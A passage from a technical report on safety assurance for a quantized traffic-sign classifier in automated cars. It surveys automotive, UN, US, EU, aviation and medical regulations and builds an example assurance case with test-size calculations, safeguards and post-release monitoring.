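2. **Safety requirements.** The developer turns the vehicle's needs into requirements for the AI system, including the range of inputs it must handle.
3. **Design.** The developer chooses the type of model and any protective measures around it.
4. **Data.** Each safety requirement leads to requirements for the dataset, such as enough images of dirty signs, and the developer records the link in both directions.
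5. **Verification and validation.** The developer tests the AI component alone, then as part of the larger system.
6. **Safety analysis.** The developer looks for the causes of errors and uses the findings to revise the requirements, data or design.
7. **Operation.** The manufacturer monitors the system in use and re-approves any modified version before release.

Another clause covers confidence in the software tools used to build the model. No clause heading mentions quantization, but several clauses apply to it. The quantizer and compiler are such tools, and testing on the target chip falls under integration. If the manufacturer requantizes a network with new scales and sends it to cars as an update, the modified system needs re-approval.

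The specification suggests adversarial testing and robustness testing, among other methods, for "value alignment", or making a system behave as people intend, according to *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a paper on language models in cars. The paper describes only a few short sections on value alignment in the specification. A developer would still have to choose the attack, the perturbation budget and the share of attacked images that the classifier must label correctly.

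### Where the numbers come from

Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate the requirements a developer might set, using a module that checks whether the car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The module must be right at least 99% of the time in normal conditions, and its accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by 5 metres, the camera image is noisy or the weather is moderately bad. If its confidence drops below 0.80, the car has 100 milliseconds to request a safe state, in which it alerts the driver and slows down.

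These figures illustrate the method and are neither limits from ISO/PAS 8800 nor test results. The 1% limit also concerns natural disturbances, not deliberate attacks. The confidence threshold is also weak against attacks, because a successful one can make a network confident in a wrong answer.

New cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the speed limit. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958 requires the system to show the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance in a road test. This threshold applies to ordinary accuracy, not robustness, and a car can meet it with the help of a map.

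General standards on neural networks offer methods for measuring robustness. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an overview, and ISO/IEC 24029-2, a methodology for formal proofs. Both are voluntary. A third part, still a draft, covers robustness assessment from a system's first design to its retirement.

### The missing step between the vehicle and the classifier

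A regulator or manufacturer usually states acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, while the team that trains a classifier needs a permitted error rate for its own component. Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the vehicle-level risk into that error rate.

For misread speed limits, a simplified version is

$$\text{crashes per kilometre} = s \times m \times c,$$

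where $s$ is the number of speed-limit signs per kilometre, $m$ is the share that the car misreads, and $c$ is the share of misreadings that lead to a crash. Suppose the manufacturer accepts one such crash in 100 million kilometres, the car passes a sign every 2 kilometres, and one misreading in 1,000 causes a crash. Then

$$m = \frac{10^{-8}}{0.5 \times 0.001} = 0.00002,$$

or one misread sign in 50,000. To support that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 150,000 representative signs without a single error. If one misreading in 100 caused a crash, the permitted rate would fall to one in 500,000. The classifier's target thus depends on the driver, the brakes and the traffic, none of which the classifier's developers control.

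For self-driving cars, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the vehicle's target in this way, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do so. ISO/PAS 8800 excludes hazard and risk analysis by design and refers to the other two standards for it, so the criticism applies as much to ISO 21448 as to ISO/PAS 8800. The criticism matters less for driver assistance, because the driver can correct most errors and a manufacturer can test a modest target, such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, directly on the road.

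Their own solution is to build in redundancy and combine the measured error rates of the parts. In one example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Allowing for the limited data, they estimate failure rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002 for the sensors and about 1.1 in 100,000 for the whole system. Testing the system only as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

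This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, which is plausible when a camera, a laser scanner and a radar are used to detect a pedestrian. It is a poor assumption for traffic signs, because radar can't read a printed number and a sticker may fool every camera on the car at once. An up-to-date map is a more independent second source. Attacks also don't occur at a natural rate, so an error rate measured on ordinary roads is of little use for estimating how often the car will misread deliberately altered signs.

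### UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global requirements for cars that do all the driving themselves. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* explains that the forum voted on the same rules twice, under two treaties with different members.

Under the 1958 treaty, countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The regulation under this treaty is still a draft, provisionally numbered 185. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's 62 members on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said it would enter into force about one month after the vote, but the treaty notice points to the end of January 2027.

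The 1998 treaty, whose parties include the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition. Its version is a global technical regulation, which becomes law in a country only when that country adopts it through its own procedures.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the UN rules for automated vehicles require a safety management system and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. Manufacturers must also test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring vehicles after sale. The system has to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the rules do not set a single performance figure. The University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) describes them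 as technology-neutral.

A technology-neutral rule can cover a network at any precision, but it gives an authority no particular reason to ask about quantization. Interpretive guidance could provide that reason. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft meant to explain, among other things, what evidence manufacturers should provide.

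Most cars on sale only assist a driver, so the new rules do not cover them. UN Regulation 171, which is already in force, covers many driver-assistance systems. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that BMW gained approval under it for hands-off driving in the iX3, which checks the driver's eyes before changing lanes.

The EU also has binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended in March 2026.

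### Federal rules in the United States

In the EU, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are binding but were mostly written for human drivers. No federal standard yet tests whether an automated driving system makes the right decision.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has proposed dropping the brake standard's requirement for a brake pedal or hand control in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the limits on stopping distance. *Federal vehicle safety at midyear* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports that the agency treats whether the car brakes at the right moment as a separate matter. A driverless car that stops within the required distance on command could therefore meet the brake standard even if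 it fails to recognize stop signs.

NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026. According to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), any resulting standard has to be practicable and use objective tests. A fixed set of altered signs would be an objective test of adversarial robustness, but manufacturers could train their networks on exactly those signs. Defences that pass such tests have often failed once attackers adapted their methods to the defences.

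Other federal measures are at different stages:

- **Changes to existing standards** are proposals. They concern gear displays, windscreen wipers, defrosters, tyre labels and brakes in vehicles without manual controls.
- **AV STEP**, a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles, never took effect. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026.
- **The SELF DRIVE Act**, which would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles, was a bill before Congress in mid-2026.
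- **Crash reporting** is binding. From June to December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes with automated driving systems and 787 with driver assistance.

NHTSA can also exempt vehicles from existing standards on conditions it sets. Bode (2026) reports in *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* that Amazon's Zoox received such an exemption and that Tesla did not seek one for its Cybercab, which the agency is investigating. Guthrie (2026) reports in *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built* that the transport department announced a further strategy for automated vehicles in September.

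American oversight works mainly after deployment. Between June 2025 and July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up on crash reports contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. An attack that caused no crash would probably never appear in these reports.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the closest that binding law comes to a robustness requirement for classifiers. High-risk AI systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the system must also have measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

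The article sets no numerical threshold and does not mention quantization. But the duty applies to the system the provider puts on the market, so robustness results from the full-precision model alone would be weak evidence of compliance.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act affects cars only indirectly. Article 2 exempts products under the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act's provisions, including Article 15, although *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes many driving components as high-risk under the Act. Instead, the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under the vehicle approval laws. Carmakers will have to make their systems resist adversarial examples only if the Commission includes that requirement in the vehicle rules.

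An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote face recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay makes little difference to cars, because the duties would not have applied to them directly.

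### Aviation and medical devices

Aviation guidance addresses converting a trained network more directly than the automotive documents do. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Under this guidance, applicants should identify every transformation of a model after training, including quantization, and check how it affects the model's behaviour. They should also verify that the final version keeps the required properties and assess any differences between the training computer and the onboard one.

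A carmaker that followed this procedure would catch many of the problems described in the previous sections. But the guidance is not binding, and it lets the applicant decide how much loss of robustness is acceptable. EASA proposed more formal provisions on trustworthy AI in November 2025. SAE and EUROCAE have been jointly writing a process standard for machine learning in aircraft (ARP6983/ED-324), which was still a draft in 2025. It will be voluntary, though regulators can accept it as one way to meet their binding safety rules. The AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly, as it does to cars.

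In the United States, medical devices need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless they belong to an exempt type. The binding cybersecurity requirements are in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which doesn't mention adversarial images. Makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet must plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities, and must be able to supply updates.

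The FDA's guidance covers adversarial inputs, but its recommendations are non-binding. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled medical devices lists "model evasion", altering an input to cause a wrong classification, among the threats that manufacturers should consider. Separate guidance, finalised in December 2024, lets a manufacturer seek advance authorisation for planned changes to a model by submitting a plan that describes each change, the tests it must pass and its likely effects. A company that expects to move a classifier to an 8-bit chip could include the conversion in such a plan, with robustness among the tests.

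European rules for medical devices may become stricter than those for cars. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, medical devices that need an outside body's assessment must meet Article 15 directly. A retinal screening classifier of this kind would need appropriate protection against adversarial examples from August 2028, while a sign classifier in a car would not unless the Commission added that requirement.

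## An assurance case for a quantized traffic-sign classifier

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This example is for a hypothetical car that adjusts its speed to the limits an 8-bit classifier reads from road signs. The pass marks are illustrative, because no standard sets them and a real manufacturer would have to justify its own.

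### The car, the hazard and the attacker

The operational design domain covers paved public roads in one country, by day and night, in any weather except snow and ice. The signs show twelve limits, from 20 to 130 km/h. Outside these conditions, the car hands speed control back to the driver.

The main hazard is that the car accepts a speed limit above the real one and speeds up, for example to 80 km/h where the limit is 30. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, also treat errors in this direction as worse. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 matters more than misreading it as 30. This case therefore counts "dangerous misreadings", in which the classifier reports too high a limit. Reporting too low a limit can cause a rear-end collision if the car brakes hard, so a full case would also set a pass mark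 for those errors.

The calculation in the previous section allowed the car one misread sign in 50,000. Suppose a check against a digital map catches at least 80% of dangerous misreadings. The classifier may then make one per 10,000 signs, because

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.2 = \frac{1}{50{,}000}.$$

The assumed attacker can stick printed patterns over up to 20% of a sign and has copies of both the full-precision model and the 8-bit one. The attacker can't run programs on the car's computer, and an infrared filter on the camera blocks attacks with invisible light. The case also has to cover tampering with software updates and bit flips caused by radiation.

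### How AMLAS arranges the argument

AMLAS is a method for building the safety argument for a machine-learning component while engineers develop it. A team at the University of York created it, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide what the car needs from the component.
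2. **Requirements.** They turn those needs into quantities they can measure.
3. **Data.** They specify, collect and check the images.
4. **Learning.** They train candidate models and choose one.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the chosen model.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the model on its target hardware and plan how to monitor it.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The full process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

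Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a stop-sign detector. The detector has to find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, with false detections in less than 1% of frames. The software for the target device quantizes the weights, so the team reruns the verification on that device.

The speed-limit case needs two changes to this plan. It adds a claim about deliberate attacks, because AMLAS mostly treats robustness as resistance to weather, sensor noise and similar variation. It also moves quantization earlier, to the learning stage. The verification team then attacks the integer model from the start, and the deployment stage checks that the chip runs exactly that model.

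The case also counts signs instead of frames. In the 5.8 seconds a car takes to cover 80 metres at 50 km/h, a 30-frame-per-second camera records about 173 frames. A detector could miss eight frames in a row and still meet the 95% requirement, so a frame average does not show whether the car ends up with the right speed limit.

### Six claims and their pass marks

| Claim | Evidence | Pass mark | What would defeat it |
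|---|---|---|---|
| The images represent the roads in the operational design domain | Records of where and when each image was taken; two independent labels per image | At least ten images of each limit for every pair of conditions | A common sign design that is missing from the images |
| The deployed model makes fewer than 1 dangerous misreading per 10,000 signs | 30,000 different signs, chosen at random and run on the chip | No dangerous misreadings | Developers who had already seen the test images |
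| The model resists adaptive attacks | 1,000 random signs, each attacked with every method in the test plan | Dangerous misreadings on at most 10% of signs | A stronger attack, or signs of gradient masking |
| The chip computes what the testers tested | Ordinary and attacked images, run on the chip and on a reference program | Every output integer is identical | A floating-point layer, or different image-resizing software in the car |
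| Printed patterns do not make the car accept too high a limit | 30 patterns, with ten approaches each at road speeds | No dangerous limit accepted | A pattern that works in light the team did not test |
| The stored network is the one the developer released | Signed updates; repeated checksums; 3,000 deliberate bit flips | The car detects every flip | A bias or scale that the checksum leaves out |

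An objection can defeat a claim in two ways, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls rebutting and undercutting. If the chip classifies a "30" sign as "80" under attack, the error rebuts the claim of robustness because it is direct evidence against it. Evidence that developers had seen the test images would undercut the accuracy claim, because the test would no longer support it, even though the claim might still be true.

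The data claim is based on pairs of conditions because covering every combination is impractical. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions, each with three or four levels: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These levels form 1,728 combinations, or 20,736 for twelve speed limits. Each speed limit has 183 pairs of levels, such as heavy fog with a damaged sign, and one image covers 15 of them.

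AMLAS uses separate sets of images for development, internal testing and verification. The data claim also covers the images used to set the activation scales during quantization.

AMLAS recommends filling the verification set, which developers must not see, with difficult but realistic cases. Such a set is good for finding weaknesses but can't show how often the classifier fails on ordinary roads, so the team needs a separate random sample of signs to measure that.

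Someone who can replace the weights can usually replace a plain checksum too, so the car must verify a digital signature that only the manufacturer can produce. Neither a checksum nor a signature detects backdoors, so the team also has to control who trains the network and scan the integer model for them.

### How many signs the test needs

If the classifier makes a dangerous misreading with probability $p$ at each sign, the probability of $n$ independent signs without one is $(1-p)^n$. The test should be long enough that a classifier with an unacceptable $p$ would get through it at most 5% of the time:

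$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives 29,956 signs, or about 30,000. Equally, no failures in $n$ trials gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. If the test does produce failures, the same bound takes more signs:

| Dangerous misreadings in the test | Signs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
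|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,600 |

A test that allows no failures often rejects good classifiers. A classifier with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still have a 26% chance of failing a test on 30,000 signs. Testing 47,500 signs and allowing one failure lowers that risk to about 8%. The team has to choose between these plans before testing, because extending a failed test until it passes would make the 95% figure meaningless.

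Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If ten classifiers all have a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one passes the 30,000-sign test is 40%. The team therefore needs new signs after a failure and a repair.

The signs also have to be independent. A thousand frames of one sign count as one trial, and signs from one town may share the same design and kind of dirt. With one sign every 2 km, the team would have to record 60,000 km of road without driving any of it twice.

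The result holds only for the mix of conditions in the sample. If 1% of the signs are in fog, the team has tested 300 foggy signs. Finding no failures among them shows only that the failure rate in fog is below about 1%.

### Why a random sample cannot rule out an attack

Suppose the classifier reads "30" as "80" only when three strips of tape are placed in a particular pattern. None of the 30,000 signs in the test has that pattern, so the classifier passes, and its failure rate on ordinary signs may be below 1 in 10,000. An attacker who finds the pattern can put it on a sign and make every passing car with this classifier misread the sign.

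The formula assumes that signs on the road come from the same distribution as the test signs. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing a sign the classifier gets wrong. Testing a million ordinary signs would not help, and neither would adding random noise to them, as the ProCerDCL experiments showed.

If a fixed attack program fails on 300 randomly chosen signs, its success rate on similar signs is probably below 1%. This result applies only to the attacks the team tried, and a better program could still succeed on every one of those signs. The attack test should therefore follow the rules for fair robustness tests given earlier.

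Even the 10% pass mark could be hard to meet, because about a quarter of unfamiliar patches still got past the QADT-R defence at 8 bits. The speed-limit test is easier in one respect, because it counts only errors that raise the limit. But if a classifier only just passed, an attacker could still choose from 100 vulnerable signs out of 1,000. The case therefore uses this test to find weaknesses and compare versions of the model, and assumes that a determined attacker can fool the classifier.

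The 300 physical drives, ten approaches for each of 30 patterns, also provide less evidence than 300 independent trials would, because a pattern that fails to fool the classifier once will usually fail again. If all ten approaches with a pattern have the same outcome, the team has only 30 independent trials, and no successful attacks among them gives an upper bound of about 10% on the attack success rate. A bound of 1% would take 300 different patterns.

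### Safeguards around the classifier

If an attacker can fool the classifier, something else has to keep the car from speeding up. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes a common design in which a simple monitor restricts the output of a complex component. Engineers can develop the monitor to a high safety standard more easily than the network. But the monitor has to handle every way the network can fail, or safety still depends partly on the network.

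In this car, the monitor prevents the speed from rising above the mapped limit unless the driver confirms the increase. Other checks add some protection, but each can fail together with the classifier.

| Safeguard | What it catches | When it fails with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Map | A reading above the mapped limit | The real limit is temporary and missing from the map |
| Radar | A limit far above the speed of the traffic ahead | The road is empty, or the other drivers are speeding |
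| Second camera and network | Errors peculiar to one camera or network | The same sticker fools both networks |
| Vote over several frames | Brief, random errors | The sticker is visible in every frame |

The benefit of voting over frames depends on how independent the errors are. If a classifier is right in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames is right 94% of the time. If a sticker causes the same error in every frame, voting doesn't correct it.

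The map is the most useful safeguard, but its errors may not be independent of the classifier's either. The probability that both fail at a sign is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{classifier fails}) \times P(\text{map fails} \mid \text{classifier fails}).$$

The last term is the probability that the map fails at signs the classifier has misread. It can be much higher than the map's overall failure rate. Suppose 5% of signs are temporary ones at roadworks, which are often dirty and missing from the map:

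| Signs | Share of all signs | Dangerous misreadings | Map fails to catch them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 80% |
| Permanent | 95% | 1 in 19,000 | 10% |
| All | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 13.5% if independent, 45% in fact |

A dangerous limit gets past both at one sign in 22,000, which misses the target of one in 50,000. If the failures were independent, the rate would be one in 74,000, which would meet it. A map compiled from the readings of cars with the same classifier would raise the rate further, because it could contain the same mistakes.

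The 30,000-sign test cannot measure this dependence, because a classifier that passes has made no dangerous misreadings to compare with the map. The team could instead collect 200 dangerous misreadings from earlier versions of the classifier and check whether the map data for each location would have caught the error. If the map would have missed at most 30 of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is just below 20%, as the case requires. This result applies to the final version only if it tends to fail on the same kinds of sign.

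An attacker can also exploit the dependence. On a road with a mapped limit of 100, a sticker that makes a temporary "60" look like "100" produces a reading that agrees with the map. The monitor can't handle this failure unless the car detects the roadworks some other way or receives live data about them. Without either, the case should exclude roadworks from the operational design domain.

A monitor that relies on the classifier's confidence can miss confident errors, whether or not an attack causes them. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested such a monitor on a simulated pedestrian detector. The detector had to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian was within 30 metres. It failed to do so in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian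 as something else, such as a statue.

Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labeled "statue". A car could apply this rule on the road only if a second source showed what the object really is. Their sample of 31 failures is also small, so the true detection rate could be as low as 79%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, and they give an upper bound of 3.6% for the false-alarm rate. This is higher than the 3% given by the $3/n$ rule because they calculated a two-sided interval.

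When the sources disagree, the car falls back to the lower of its current speed and the mapped limit. It alerts the driver and slows gently if needed. If the driver does not respond and the car has no reliable limit, it slows further and stops where it is safe.

### Monitoring after release

A failure rate that is hard to measure before release can become obvious in a large fleet. Suppose 10,000 cars each pass 30 signs a day. At the permitted rate, they make 30 dangerous misreadings a day, and the map fails to catch six of them. If one in 1,000 of these uncaught misreadings causes a crash, the fleet has about two crashes a year. The manufacturer should decide before release whether that crash rate is acceptable.

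Paterson and colleagues distinguish monitoring in the running system from monitoring of wider changes that could make the requirements unsuitable. The car's software checks at run time whether the classifier agrees with the map, the weather is within the operational design domain and the checksums are correct. Staff at the manufacturer review a random sample of images as well as those where the classifier and map disagree, because a misread temporary sign can match an outdated map.

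Reports from several cars can also expose an attack. If successive cars' readings differ from the map at a sign that earlier cars read correctly, someone should inspect the sign for a sticker. This protects later drivers but not the first ones to pass.

Some hazards may appear only once a system is in use. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Deployment revealed that it could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a problem nobody had identified during design. The team then reconsidered its original hazard analysis. A carmaker might have to do the same if drivers began to rely on the displayed limit and stopped looking at signs.

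### Changes that require new evidence

AMLAS applies its deployment stage to every update as well as to the first release. How much evidence the team has to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|
| New compiler, same integer weights | Agreement between the chip and the reference program |
| New bit width, scales or rounding method | Accuracy, attacks, agreement, physical trials and weight integrity |
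| Retrained weights | All tests of the model, with signs the developers have not seen |
| New chip | Agreement, weight integrity and processing speed |
| New camera or lens | Data, accuracy, attacks and physical trials |
| New map supplier | Joint failures of the map and the classifier |
| New published attack | Attacks and physical trials |
| New country | All six claims and the safeguards |

A new compiler needs the least work because the assurance case requires the recompiled program to produce the same integers as the old one. If every output matches, the earlier accuracy and attack results still apply. If any output differs, the team has to find the cause and either correct it or treat the program as a new model. The comparison should include artificial inputs that push sums to the ends of their range, because ordinary photographs may never trigger an overflow.

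Changing the bit width changes the model, even if its average accuracy stays the same. The map may also fail at different signs than before, so the team has to check the new model's misreadings against it again.

### Can the case justify a decision already made?

Critics object that people who have already decided to release a product will write an assurance case that supports the decision. The best-known example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, an aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review, excerpted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, describes a safety case that took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, spoke of a culture of "paper safety" in a speech (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The review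 recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

Carmakers face the same temptation. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) reports that the industry widely treats the argument as something to finish at the end of development. By then, a failed test can delay a launch. Suppose the classifier makes one dangerous misreading in 30,000 signs. The team could decide that the sign was too dirty to belong to the operational design domain, remove it and report no failures. The argument would then look complete while depending on a false failure rate.

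Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that confirmation bias and late paperwork are real weaknesses, but blames them on how people build safety cases. In his method, engineers look for challenges after each step of the argument, then add independent review and update the case when the system changes. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further and proposes a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. For the speed-limit classifier, an engineer writing the counter-case would look for roads where the map and the classifier both fail.

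Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, gave another reply on a mailing list, asking why confirmation bias would not affect the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation just as badly (Ladkin, 2014). The point is fair, but it does not show that assurance cases work. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) concede that the evidence for their value is poor and the worry about confirmation bias credible. They argue that the useful question is whether assurance cases do better than alternatives such as detailed, prescriptive standards, which researchers have hardly tested. Their concession is more persuasive because Hawkins helped to develop AMLAS.

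A confidence score would not resolve doubts about the argument. Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* that scoring an argument with about 350 elements takes 13 to 26 hours, assuming five minutes per judgement about a piece of evidence. A reviewer would need much longer than five minutes to determine whether an attack on a quantized network failed because of gradient masking. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds little evidence that such scores are trustworthy in practice.

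For this classifier, the most useful protection is to set the pass marks, the number of signs and the rules for excluding a sign before anyone sees the results. Someone outside the development team should then decide whether the dirty sign counts, and have the authority to stop the release if it does.
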